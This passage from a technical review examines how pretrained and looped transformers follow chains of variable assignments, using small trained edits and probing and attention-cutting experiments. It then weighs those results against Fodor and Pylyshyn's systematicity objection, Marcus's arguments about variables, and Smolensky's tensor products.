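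Other models gained too. With the edit at the best layer tested, eight of the thirteen base models reached at least 24 lines, the length of the longest programs in that test. The smallest models gained less. Qwen3-0.6B reached 13 lines and Llama-3.2-1B reached 6.

### How the relay gets further

Jin and colleagues probed the edited Qwen3-8B on sixteen-line chains, again counting a line as resolved if a probe identifies its chain at least 75% of the time. They also measured how far up its own chain each line attends.

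| After layer | Last resolved line | Attention reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 2 lines up |
| 17 | 6 | 2 lines up |
| 18 | 6 | 2 lines up |
| 19 | 8 | 3 lines up |
| 20 | 9 | 4 lines up |
| 21 | 13 | 6 lines up |
| 22 | 16 | 7 lines up |

Up to layer 15, only the first three lines are resolved. After that, a line can copy its chain's mark from any resolved line within range of its attention, and no layer advances the relay beyond that range. For example, nine lines are resolved after layer 20, and attention in layer 21 reaches six lines up. Lines 10 to 15 could therefore copy from a resolved line, and the probes show that lines 10 to 13 do. In layer 22, every remaining line is within range.

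A head has to match a name to attend six lines up the same chain, but a line like `F = E` contains only its parent's name. The other names probably reach it through attention to the parent. `F = E` can pick up D from the line `E = D` in one layer, and in a later layer it can pick up C, which `E = D` has meanwhile received from its own parent. Consistent with this, names from three to seven lines up become readable by probes in order of distance, over layers 17 to 23. Probe accuracy is low, falling from 41% for the nearest of these names to 14% for the furthest, where chance is 3%. In Ouro, a looped model, blocking attention to the parent during the second loop cut the accuracy for names four lines up from 29% to 18%, close to the 13% after the first loop.

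At the final token, the model then mostly reads the result. When Jin and colleagues redirected the pointer on line two and restored its original vector at later positions, the effect moved down the program lines and reached the final token in layers 23 to 25.

The strongest evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which Jin and colleagues blocked each line's attention to selected other lines. They tested programs with two chains, where guessing between the root values is right half the time.

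| Attention cut | 6 lines | 8 lines | 12 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the parent, layers 14–22 | 53% | 48% | 55% |
| To the matching line of the other chain | 99% | 93% | 90% |
| To the parent, layers 23–29 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Blocking attention to the parent reduces accuracy to chance, but only if it is blocked while the relay is running. Jin and colleagues also found that removing the ten parent-reading heads lowered accuracy from 89% to 53%. Removing eight heads that read further up the chain left accuracy at 65% on sixteen-line interleaved programs, compared with 90% after removing eight random heads from the same layers.

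The edit also has to act on the program's tokens. Training and applying it only there gave 82% accuracy on programs with three interleaved sixteen-line chains, compared with 78% when it acted everywhere. Applying it only at the query let the model follow chains just two to four lines longer.

### Reading further without doubling

The growing attention distances resemble pointer doubling, but in the edited Qwen3-8B the distance mostly grows by one or two lines per layer instead of doubling. A head can also spread its attention over as many as five earlier lines instead of reading from only one. Doubling could cover sixteen lines in four layers after the initial lookup, whereas this relay takes seven layers.

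Jin and colleagues found the same kind of relay in 24 small looped transformers that they trained from scratch on assignment programs. Across 165 layer steps, the relay's progress matched the attention distance exactly in 108, fell short of it in 49, and exceeded it in 8. In a twelve-layer model that never attended beyond the parent, the relay advanced exactly one line per layer for seven layers.

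How far up the heads attend seems to depend on how many layers the model has relative to the length of its training chains. Among models trained on chains of up to eight lines, those with four to eight layers attended two or three lines up, while twelve-layer models attended only to the parent. Models of the same depth attended further when trained on chains of up to sixteen lines. This supports the earlier suggestion that a model learns to combine hops when it has too few layers for the chains in its training data.

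### Where the edit has to go

Qwen3-8B reached 20.5 lines with the edit at layer 20, but only 5.2 with the edit at layer 21. OLMo-3-7B dropped from 21.5 to 6.6 lines when the edit moved from layer 12 to 15, and Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 16.6 to 2.9 between layers 13 and 15. Second training runs showed the same drops.

Layers after the last one where the edit works can still help resolve the chain. With the edit at layer 14, Qwen3-8B resolves seven of its sixteen lines in layers 21 and 22. An edit at layer 20 starts a relay that reaches three to five lines up by layer 24, but after an edit at layer 21, attention stays close to the parent and no relay starts.

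Jin and colleagues tried to predict this limit from the unedited model, using the midpoint of pointer reading, which is layer 20.5 in Qwen3-8B. They developed the predictor on five models and registered predictions for four others before seeing those models' results. A prediction counted as correct if it fell between the last layer that worked and the next one tested, give or take one layer.

| Model | Last working layer and next tested | Predicted limit |
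|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 and 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 and 22 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 and 27 | 23 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 22 and 26 | 19 |

Three of the four predictions were correct, which met the success criterion set beforehand. Two simpler rules registered at the same time did worse. Choosing the layer at 45% of the model's depth was right for one model, and subtracting 11.5 from the layer where the noun is copied was right for two. But over all nine models, the predictor's average error was 2.22 layers, compared with 2.27 for a rule chosen afterwards, which takes the layer at 48% of the depth. The measurement therefore narrows the search for a good layer, but starting a little before the middle of the model does so about as well.

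### Looped models before and after the edit

A looped model that runs a block of 24 layers four times computes as many steps in sequence as a 96-layer model but has a quarter of the layer weights. The number of loops can also change after training, so a model could in principle run more loops for a longer chain.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens with four loops. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers per loop. Another looped model, Huginn, has a core of four layers, which ran 32 times on average during training. Jin and colleagues tested these models on programs with two chains, counting an answer as correct if the right root value was more probable than the wrong one. The table gives Ouro-1.4B's reach in lines.

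| Loops | Unedited | Edit in first loop only | Edit in every loop, trained up to 20 lines | Edit in every loop, trained up to 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 21.5 | 17 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 26 | 27 | 60 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 25 | 37 | 146 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 24 | 41 | at least 160 |

Without the edit, extra loops barely help. Ouro's relay never reliably gets to line five, even after six loops, and Huginn's reach stays at 1.4 to 1.6 lines after 8, 16 or 32 repetitions. Ouro-2.6B has twice as many layers per loop but does about as well as the smaller model. The layers evidently repeat much the same short computation.

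With an edit of 32,769 parameters at layer 6, each loop continues where the previous one stopped. On forty-line programs, the relay reached line 4 after one loop, line 9 after two, line 25 after three and line 40 after four, almost entirely in layers 7 to 15 of each loop. After eight loops, the model still answered 87% of 160-line programs correctly, although no training chain was longer than 40 lines. These longest results come from two-chain programs in level order. A second training run reached 52 lines after four loops, compared with 60 in the first. An edit trained on programs with two to four chains reached about 37 lines on programs with four.

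Too many loops undo the gain. After twelve loops, the edited Ouro got only 91% of four-line chains right, and its reach fell to about 20 lines. Huginn's best edit reached 58 lines after 16 loops, 30 after 32 and 13 after 64. Both models peaked at about twice the number of loops used to train the edit.

An ordinary model can also repeat its useful layers. Jin and colleagues repeated layers 14 to 22 of Qwen3-8B, applying an edit on each pass. Exact accuracy on 64-line programs rose from 34% with a single pass to 66% with one repeat and 92% with two.

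### Models that learn with repeated layers

Ouro and Huginn learned from ordinary text, where little depends on following long chains. Looped models trained on multi-step tasks from the start can learn to use their loops. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the k-hop task using a single layer run six times. It answered 99.5% of 32-hop questions correctly, compared with 99.6% for six separate layers and 49% for one layer run once. Guessing gives at least 25%. The repeated layer must combine hops, since it handles 32 hops in six passes.

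Repeated layers don't always learn to do this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped models on running products, where the model has to combine all the operations up to each position. A model can compute these products in a logarithmic number of steps, and standard transformers learn a parallel method of that kind. The looped models instead solved a fixed number of further positions in each loop, usually the smallest number that training allowed. They advanced exactly one position per loop when they had as many loops as positions, two when they had half as many, and four when they had a quarter as many.

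The edits to Ouro follow a similar pattern. In the first loop, an edit trained with one loop reached 12.5 lines, one trained with two reached 4.4, and one trained with four reached 1.9. The number of loops used in training thus affects how far the model gets in its first loop, and extra loops at test time don't always make up for training with fewer. When the model ran a second loop, the one-loop edit fell back to about two lines.

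Even with enough passes through a repeated layer, accuracy can collapse at a particular chain length. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained such a layer to decide whether one node of a graph leads to another, on paths of one to five hops. The layer could move information along only one edge per pass. With at least as many passes as hops, the model was perfect up to eight hops but at chance at ten. Using one pass fewer than the number of hops also reduced it to chance. A model with vectors twice as wide got 84% at ten hops, so the limit came partly from the model's size, but no version solved twelve. An ordinary transformer trained on the same paths got 77% at six hops and was at chance at eight. Accuracy declined gradually on two other tasks, nested true-or-false expressions and family relations described in sentences, where a pass could use information from further away.

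In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to chain facts stored in their weights. The models trained on chains of up to 12 hops, with a fixed number of loops. Given more loops at test time, a model trained with six loops could follow 14 hops, and one trained with eight could follow 19. Beyond a certain number of loops, the models became less confident in the right answer at every chain length.

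In these models, the loops do produce one intermediate result after another. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, read the intermediate entities, in the order of the chain, from the models of Kohli and colleagues. When they replaced the part of one position's vector that represents the current entity, the later entities and the final answer changed to match. As a control, they took the replacement from a question that had reached the same entity by a different relation, and the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

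*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) turned Qwen2.5-0.5B into a looped model by repeating its middle twelve layers. The prompts list rules such as "Ben passes to Max" and ask where a chain of passes ends. Training first scored the model on the name it held after each loop, and the model learned to follow one rule per loop. It kept doing so when training scored only the final answer, and its accuracy stayed at 70% or more up to 18 steps, roughly 1.5 times the depth it had trained on. Training an adapter of 6 million parameters worked almost as well overall as retraining 180 million. Jin and colleagues needed far fewer parameters because their edit starts a computation that the layers can already carry out, whereas Shapiro's training had to build the loop.

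Chen's experiments seem to contradict this, because grading every step lowered accuracy at ten hops from 84% to chance. But Chen's loss graded the final answer after every pass, including passes too early for information about a distant node to have arrived, so the model learned to guess from superficial features of the graph. Shapiro's loss graded only the next name in the chain, which one more pass could supply.

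### Why too many loops hurt

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain the decline mathematically in a simplified model that decides which nodes of a graph are connected. After t loops, its state is

$$H_t=E+\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t}-E\right)$$

The matrix P spreads information from each node to its neighbours. Because the exponent is 3^t, each loop triples the distance covered. The matrix E treats all nodes as equally connected, so only the second term distinguishes separate parts of the graph. Training produces a γ slightly below 1 unless the training loops solve the training graphs completely. Information doesn't travel far enough when there are few loops, but when there are many, the power of γ shrinks the second term until the state is close to E and the model predicts connections that don't exist.

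Only a limited range of loop counts works. A model trained with three loops on four-node paths solved sixteen-node paths with six loops but failed with fewer or more. The analysis covers attention without the softmax and a model without feed-forward networks, so it shows how too many loops can cause failure, but not that Ouro fails for this reason.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside small looped transformers that had learned to follow relations from entity to entity. In one type, each position passes an intermediate entity on to the next. After a few more loops, that entity was still readable at its position 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for producing the correct next entity had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a fixed vector, the average difference between fresh and old states, raised the score to 0.70. The next step therefore can't always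 use a value that is still readable, which is another reason for caution with probes.

The other type keeps the current entity at the final token, and this state itself deteriorated on long inputs. On 30-token inputs, this type took the correct next hop only 5.5% of the time for the hops tested. Replacing the final token's state with the one from a 20-token version of the same input raised this to 83.6%. Neither type reliably recovered from an error, so one mistake tended to make the rest of the chain wrong.

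### What the edit teaches and what the frozen layers do

Jin and colleagues trained their edit on up to 19,200 assignment programs, and the training does teach the model something new. Unedited models don't start a long relay, and the edited ones also learn the form of the answer. But most of the evidence suggests that the layers after the edit move along the chain, which would be a skill the model already had.

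Whether an edit worked depended on its position. In Qwen3-8B, no edit at the input of layer 26 enabled the model to pick the right chain, although ten layers with attention heads remained after it. With a 168-million-parameter edit there, the model scored 56% on 24-line programs, where guessing between the two root values would score 50%. With the same kind of edit at layer 14, it scored 95.5%. So following a long chain takes more than a large number of trained parameters.

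Ouro provides a more direct test, because an edit can be limited to the first loop. With such an edit, reach still rose from 9.5 lines after two loops to 21.5 after three, and the increase came entirely from unmodified layers. Jin and colleagues showed this only up to about 25 lines. The edits behind the 60- and 160-line results act in every loop, so some of those gains may depend on repeating the edit.

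Pretraining history also matters. Jin and colleagues trained the same edit, at layer 6, on three pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B.

| Text seen in pretraining | Reach unedited | Reach with edit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 billion tokens | below 2 lines | about 1.5 lines |
| 84 billion tokens | below 2 lines | 10.2 lines |
| 336 billion tokens | below 2 lines | 23.7 lines |

With the edit, the earliest checkpoint answered 99% of one-line chains correctly but only 58.5% of two-line chains, so it could look up a value but not follow a link. The edit was trained the same way at every checkpoint, so the difference between checkpoints must come from what the model learned in between. The model's score without the edit hardly changed, so ordinary tests would have missed this progress.

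What the eight trained directions encode is still unclear. When Jin and colleagues removed everything in those directions after the relay, the probes still identified the chain about 95% of the time, so the edit doesn't simply write the marks on the lines itself. Most plausibly, it changes the state of the program lines so that existing heads keep passing the mark along. An unedited model's score is therefore a poor measure of what its weights can support, though it is still the right measure of how the model will perform without an edit. The detailed traces cover only Qwen3-8B and Ouro-1.4B. Each task format needed its own training, though an edit trained on three-chain code also raised accuracy on five-line chains in English sentences from 0% to 94%.

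### Questions over real paragraphs

Jin and colleagues also tested whether early edits help outside artificial programs, using MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining two to four facts from different paragraphs. They trained new edits on these questions, gave the models the relevant paragraphs in random order and asked for direct answers. The table shows the share of 900 questions answered with exactly the expected words.

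| Model | Unedited | With best early edit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% | 64.3% (layer 6) | 11.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 54.4% | 63.9% (layer 4) | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.8% | 64.7% (layer 4) | 17.9 |

They picked the best layer using the same 900 questions, so these gains are probably a little too high. At layer 14, which they had chosen in advance using the programs, Qwen3-8B gained 9.3 points on average over three training runs. An edit at layer 30 lowered its score by 1.6 points. On a set of 300 questions, Ouro-1.4B's score rose from 48.3% to 60% after four loops.

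A control edit trained in the same way on SQuAD, whose questions need only one fact, did not improve the MuSiQue score, so the gain doesn't come just from practice at answering briefly from a paragraph. It may not come from a relay either, because adding one fixed vector to every token at layer 14 improved Qwen3-8B by 7.8 points, nearly as much as the edit did. Jin and colleagues take the MuSiQue results as evidence about where to place an edit and leave open whether the same mechanism is at work.

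## Whether these results answer the classical objection to neural networks

Transformers trained on assignment programs learn to store values under names and look them up again. Long before transformers, critics argued that neural networks could not do this in the general way people do unless they implemented a symbol system. The critics were interested in the human mind, and most of the networks they discussed were models of human thinking or of children learning language. But they also made claims about what networks can learn, and the results on assignment chains bear on those claims.

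### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

The best-known version of the objection is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Connectionism treats thinking as activity that spreads through a network of simple units, and learning as a change in the connections between them. They object that human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, but people don't know their own language that way.

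Two properties of what they call a Classical system explain this. Its complex representations consist of parts that are also representations, so the expression for "A and B" literally contains the expression for A. Its operations depend on the form of an expression, so a rule that turns "P and Q" into P works for any P and Q. The two sentences about John have the same parts and grammar, so a Classical system that handles one will handle the other.

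In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss, one node stands for "A and B" and another stands for A. A connection can make the "A and B" node activate the A node, but no part of the "A and B" node means A, and the connection doesn't help the network infer C from "C and D". Such a network could lack this ability for any set of premises. For example, it could infer a part from premises with one, three or five parts but not from premises with two, four or six.

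Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that building networks without gaps is not enough, because a theory must also explain why minds always turn out systematic, and a Classical architecture is the only known mechanism that ensures it. They accept networks that implement such an architecture. A VAX, a common computer at the time, is also a network of elements that pass signals to each other, yet it runs programs that operate on symbols. On this view, the symbol system explains the thinking, and the network describes the hardware it runs on.

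Connectionists therefore faced a dilemma, since a network either has gaps or merely implements a symbol system. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) states this as a challenge to explain systematicity without merely implementing a symbol system, and notes that it was generally unclear whether the proposed models met the challenge. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the premise, arguing that the two camps could not mainly be disagreeing about whether representations have structure, because connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks.

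### A network that cannot copy a 1

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, made a narrower objection that is easier to test. It concerns learning, since Marcus accepts that a network with the right weights can represent a general rule. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) gives the example of a network trained to copy four binary digits. The training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each with itself as the correct output. People who see these examples and are then given 1111 answer 1111, but the network usually answers 1110.

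The reason lies in how backpropagation, the standard training method, changes the weights. Each digit has its own input unit and its own output unit, with hidden units in between. For a weight from input unit i to hidden unit j, and for a weight from hidden unit j to output unit k, the changes are

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,\delta_j\,x_i,\qquad \Delta v_{jk}=\eta\,\varepsilon_k\,h_j$$

Here η is the learning rate, x_i and h_j are the activities of the input and hidden units, δ_j is the error passed back to the hidden unit, and ε_k is the error signal of output unit k alone. The fourth input is always 0 in training, so the weights that lead out of it never change. The target for the fourth output is also always 0, so its weights learn to produce 0. The other three outputs learn to copy, but their errors don't appear in the formula for the fourth output's weights. Marcus calls this training independence.

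A unit that has been active in training can have the same problem. Marcus gave another network an extra input that indicated whether to copy the digits or invert them. He trained it to invert all sixteen inputs, but to copy only those whose fourth digit was 0. It still failed to copy 1111, although the fourth digit had often been 1 in the inversion training.

Marcus defines a training space to state the limit generally. A new input lies inside this space if each of its feature values occurred in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise. According to Marcus, the usual networks of the 1990s could generalise a rule such as copying inside the training space but not outside it. His proof covers feedforward networks and simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time.

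A network avoids this problem if a single unit represents a whole number by its activity and has a connection of strength 1 to an output unit, because it then copies every number, including unfamiliar ones. Marcus counts this as an operation over a variable, with the unit as the variable and its activity as the value. He concludes that a mind or network that generalises freely must have such operations in some form, and that the open question is how it implements them.

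Marcus also trained a simple recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily". The network could not complete "a blicket is a", because the new word had its own untrained unit. An induction head is well suited to this sentence, since it finds the earlier "a" and copies the word after it. However, the evidence for such heads comes from tokens that appeared in the model's training data.

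### The infant experiment

In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues published evidence that seven-month-old infants generalise outside their experience. The infants listened for two minutes to three-word "sentences" that followed either an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga", or an ABB pattern. They then heard sentences made of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". They looked longer at a flashing light when the speaker beside it played the pattern they had not heard before, so they had learned something that didn't depend on the particular words.

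McClelland and Plaut replied that the findings have no bearing on whether infants learn abstract rules, and described ways statistical learning could produce the findings. Other researchers built networks that reproduced the result, and within a year Marcus counted at least nine models. He argues that the successful ones contain an operation that applies to every possible word. Seidenberg and Elman's model got its training signal from an outside device that checked whether two syllables were the same. Shultz's model used a single unit for each word position, which builds in copying. Dominey and Ramus tested their model with and without a register-like memory, and only the version with that memory reproduced the result.

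The most serious rival was a model by Altmann and Dienes, which has no such operation but learns new sentences faster if they fit the old pattern. Marcus and Bandi Rao tested a further prediction of this model, that after certain training infants would look longer at "fe wo fe" than at "fe wo wo", and infants did the opposite. This counts against the model, but Marcus sorted the other models himself, and a critic could dispute which of them contain a rule. Wu and colleagues also cite later work on the connectionist side, a 2023 article by Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues on relational reasoning in what its title calls nonsymbolic networks.

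Li and Webb's transformers, described earlier, learned the same two patterns as the infants. When each token had only one role in training, they failed to generalise, as Marcus would expect, since experience with a token in one role did not carry over to the other. They succeeded with more varied data, which shows that a transformer can learn the general pattern if its training requires it.

### Smolensky's tensor products

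In 1990, Smolensky replied with a way to represent bindings in ordinary vectors. He multiplied every number in the value's vector by every number in the name's vector, which gives a table called a tensor product. The tables for several pairs can then be added together. Adding the name and value vectors themselves would lose the pairing, because a+3+b+7 is the same sum as a+7+b+3.

For example, take the program a = 3, b = 7. Let the name a be the vector (0.6, 0.8) and b be (0.8, −0.6), and let the values 3 and 7 be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The table that holds both assignments is

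$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\\1.4&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

To look up a, we multiply each row entry by entry with the vector for a and add the products. The first row gives 0.6×0.6 + 0.8×0.8 = 1, the second gives 0.8×0.6 − 0.6×0.8 = 0, and the third gives 1.4×0.6 + 0.2×0.8 = 1. The result is (1, 0, 1), which represents the value 3. The same calculation with b gives (0, 1, 1), which represents 7.

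The lookup is exact because the vectors for a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. If b were (1, 0), its dot product with a would be 0.6, and looking up a would return the vector for 3 plus 0.6 times the vector for 7. So when the vectors for two names are not perpendicular, looking up one name also returns part of the other's value.

Marcus credits tensor products with two advantages over a separate unit for every possible pair of variable and value. They can represent a new value as soon as it has a vector, and they can need far fewer units. With 128 values and four variables, there would be 512 separate units, while he counts 23 units for the tensor product. But his count allows only two numbers for each name, and vectors of two numbers can keep at most two variables exactly apart at once. He still doubts that tensor products explain how people represent nested structures. He also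 notes that a tensor product only represents bindings, and that storing them or applying operations to them takes further machinery. To follow a chain, for example, that machinery has to read a value, use it as the next name and read again.

Attention is machinery of this kind. If we leave out the softmax, the step that turns scores into shares, the output of a head with query q, keys k and values v is

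$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j\cdot q)=\Big(\sum_j v_j\,k_j^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

The bracket on the right is a sum of tensor products whose names are the keys, and multiplying it by q is the lookup from the example. The softmax sharpens the lookup, so names that overlap somewhat cause less error.

Wu and colleagues' trained network, though, has a separate vector for each program line, in which the name and the digit occupy different directions. Because each pair has its own vector, the network doesn't have to multiply names by values to keep the pairs apart. This is closer to the registers that Marcus proposes as the basis of variables in the brain, which are small stores that keep one value each.

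### New pairs of familiar symbols

Wu and colleagues' network did about as well when a tenth of the letter-digit pairs were held out of training as when it was trained on all of them. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, this is the right kind of evidence, and it shows that the network is systematic over these pairs. Memorizing b=8 and c=5 would not help with b=5, just as memorizing "John loves the girl" would not help with "the girl loves John".

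The same result doesn't address Marcus's objection. Every letter and every digit occurred in training, so the held-out pairs lie inside the training space, where he expects networks to succeed.

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) provide a similar case in *Circuit explained*. They gave a small transformer prompts that define symbols, such as B for blue and D for pink, and functions that rearrange them. In one prompt, the function S turns "B S D" into "pink blue pink". The model then had to apply the function to other symbols, and did so correctly on 94% of held-out prompts. They found that the model converts the function's output into positions (third, first, third), links these positions to the new symbols and outputs their colours. It thus applies a function without any stored knowledge of what that function means, as an operation over variables should. But the held-out prompts are new only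 as combinations, and the individual symbols and functions in them may have occurred in training.

Pretrained models have passed a test closer to the infant experiment. Detkov and colleagues gave every person and thing in their chains an invented name, and the best models still followed three hops. An invented name is new as a whole but made of word pieces the model has seen many times. Marcus grants that a network can generalise to new items if they differ only in ways it has already learned, and names built from familiar word pieces probably meet that condition.

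### Parts and operations

The separate directions for names and digits are relevant to the first of Fodor and Pylyshyn's two properties, which requires that a complex representation contain its parts and that those parts cause what the system does next. At the end of the line b=8, the vector contains a component for b and a component for 8, and swapping one of them usually changes the network's behaviour as changing that symbol should. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised in 1988, the node for "b is 8" would have no such parts.

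Head 8.3, which helps with the second and third hops, is relevant to the other property. It selects a line by its name and copies whichever digit is stored there, so its operation depends on form, at least for the symbols used in training.

However, the programs test only a small part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn mean by structure. A Classical system can nest expressions without limit, as in "(A or B) and (C or D)". Each assignment in these programs pairs a name with a constant or another name, so nothing nests. A network could master these pairs and still have no general way to build larger structures from them.

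The systematic behaviour seems to come from training rather than from the transformer's design. When Wu and colleagues used easier programs in early experiments, their models learned shortcuts, so the same architecture can be unsystematic if the data allow it. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded an explanation of why a system must be systematic, and the transformer alone doesn't provide one. The architecture and suitable training data together do explain why these particular networks are systematic. These experiments can't settle whether human experience could help explain why minds are systematic.

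### A gap on line 1

The network of Wu and colleagues also has the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn say a Classical mind would not have. It keeps an early shortcut for answers on line 1, and that shortcut fails in programs much shorter or longer than those in training. So in a ten-line program, the network can find a value if the chain starts on line 5 but often not if it starts on line 1. Both problems have the same form, and a system that always applied the same lookup would solve both.

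This doesn't cancel the evidence for a general mechanism, but it does mean that no single rule describes the whole network.

### Short chains

Pretrained models lose track after a few lines, but this apparent failure to follow a rule gives Fodor and Pylyshyn little support for their objection. They exempt problems of the same logical type that differ in length, and say it would not be surprising if a mind could solve only the short ones. They also distinguish what a person knows from how well the person performs. More time or a pencil and paper can improve someone's performance without teaching them anything new about their language.

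Written steps help a language model much as paper helps a person, and so do the extra loops in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The small edit to Qwen3-8B, which let it follow chains of 24 lines, also suggests that the unedited model had much of the ability but didn't use it. The analogy with paper is imperfect because the edit changes the model itself.

Similarly, Marcus points out that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can copy only a limited range of inputs if its tape is finite, so limits of this kind can't distinguish a symbol system from any other system. A more useful comparison would keep the chain length fixed and vary the names. A pretrained model that followed three-line chains with some variable names but not others would show a failure of systematicity.

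### Is the residual stream a symbol system?

Wu and colleagues present their result as a bridge between the two camps. They write that the network acquires symbolic abilities "without built-in symbolic operations" by using its residual stream as addressable memory. But a classicist could accept all their measurements and conclude that the network succeeds because it has learned to implement a Classical architecture.

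Some apparent differences between transformers and Classical machines don't matter here. The network contains no written rule for dereferencing, but Fodor and Pylyshyn don't require one. They allow a Classical machine's program to be part of its wiring, as long as the symbols it works on are explicit. They also argued that a network can't expand its memory the way a Turing machine can get more tape, because adding units means adding connections, which makes it a different machine. This doesn't apply to a transformer, because a longer program adds more vectors and the same weights process all of them. But the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many times the network can read its memory.

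Marcus lists five things a system needs in order to generalise freely over variables. The network of Wu and colleagues has most of them.

| Requirement | In the trained network |
|---|---|
| Variables are distinct from their values | Names and digits lie in different directions |
| The system represents relationships between variables | For a line such as q=b, heads copy the digit of b to the line that defines q |
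| It binds a value to a variable | One line's vector holds a name and a digit |
| It applies operations to any value whatever | It does so for the 26 letters and ten digits in training, and Wu and colleagues did not test others |
| It learns relationships from examples | It learned them from 450,000 programs |

Marcus also suspects that the brain has basic instructions, such as "copy" and "compare", that work on any content. Attention does something very similar, since it compares queries with keys and copies the matching values. As Wu and colleagues say, nobody built variable binding into the transformer, but its design includes the two instructions that binding needs. Training determines what a head compares and copies.

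To decide whether a network implements a symbolic algorithm, Marcus asks whether its predictions and intermediate states systematically match the algorithm's. He adds that the algorithm must be a reasonable one, since a program that simulates the network always matches it trivially. Interchange interventions test whether the intermediate states match.

By this standard the match is good but incomplete. Swapping the digit or the name usually had the predicted effect, but in a machine with true registers it always would. The failures could mean that the network's names and digits are less separate than symbols in a computer, or that Wu and colleagues' method found the wrong directions for some names or digits.

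Transformers with known registers could help tell these explanations apart, and Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) built some in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. They accept the second half of the dilemma and implement a symbol system deliberately. A programmer writes a list of productions, each with a condition and an action, and a compiler turns the list into transformer weights without any training. The residual stream at each position has separate registers for the symbol, its position and facts about its place in a larger structure. One production can check several registers at once and change the registers at chosen positions.

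The abstract of *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers* reports that the compiled transformer performs perfectly on a task that requires it to infer a hidden grammatical structure from its prompt and then reason with it. The programming language is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation given enough memory and time. Another tool, Tracr, compiles programs in a simpler language, RASP, and also gives every intermediate variable its own part of the residual stream.

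These compiled networks prove that a transformer can be a fully Classical machine, but not that training ever produces one. They would make a good control for the swapping experiments because their true registers are known. Researchers could run Wu and colleagues' search for name and digit directions on a compiled network. If some swaps failed there too, the failures in the trained network would probably be due to the method. If every swap worked, the trained network's symbols would be only approximate.

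On current evidence, the general lookup can fairly be called an implementation for the symbols the network was trained on. Calling it merely an implementation is harder to defend. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a theory of implementation to biophysics or quantum mechanics, which may tell us little about how a mind reasons. But in this network, details below the level of symbols predict some of its answers. Nobody could predict the failures on line 1 from a symbolic description of the lookup, but they follow from a head that looks back a fixed number of tokens.

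### Names the network has never seen

Marcus's condition requires a variable name that no training program contains. To meet it, an experimenter could remove the letters x, y and z from all of Wu and colleagues' training programs but keep them in the vocabulary. The input vectors for these letters would then stay almost exactly at their random starting values, much like the weights from the fourth digit in Marcus's copying network. The test programs would use these letters as links in the queried chain, and the answer should not be on line 1, where the shortcut could find it without using any variable names.

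The measured directions give some reason to expect that the model will have trouble with an untrained letter. Wu and colleagues found 26 directions for the 26 letters, in vectors of 512 numbers. A random vector has on average about 5% of its squared length in any 26 of 512 directions. If the heads compare names only along those 26, an untrained letter would match itself very weakly. The early layers could still strengthen the match, for example by scaling the new vector up, so the experiment is needed to settle the question.

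Holding out a digit would be a worse test. The network has to output the digit as its answer, and training lowers the score of any output that is never correct, so even a perfect lookup would end in a wrong answer. Holding out a variable name avoids this problem because the network never has to output one.

If the network failed on the new letters, training it with a fresh random vector for each variable in every program might fix the problem. No name would then have weights of its own, and the network could succeed only by comparing vectors. Success with new random vectors would show that a network can avoid the limit in Marcus's proof through the way it encodes names. It would not contradict the proof, because all 512 numbers in the vectors would have varied in training and the new names would fall inside the training space.

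A further experiment would be modeled on the one in which Marcus's network could invert a digit but not copy it. During training, the letter z would appear only in lines such as z=4, never on the right-hand side, and the test would include q=z. Earlier results suggest different outcomes. Exoo and colleagues' transformer handled variables in positions where it had never seen them, whereas Li and Webb's models stopped using the general method when every token had only one role. The difference may be that Exoo and colleagues' model could learn the general rule from its other variables. Restricting one letter, then five, then all 26 would show how much variety in training a transformer needs before it treats a name as a variable.
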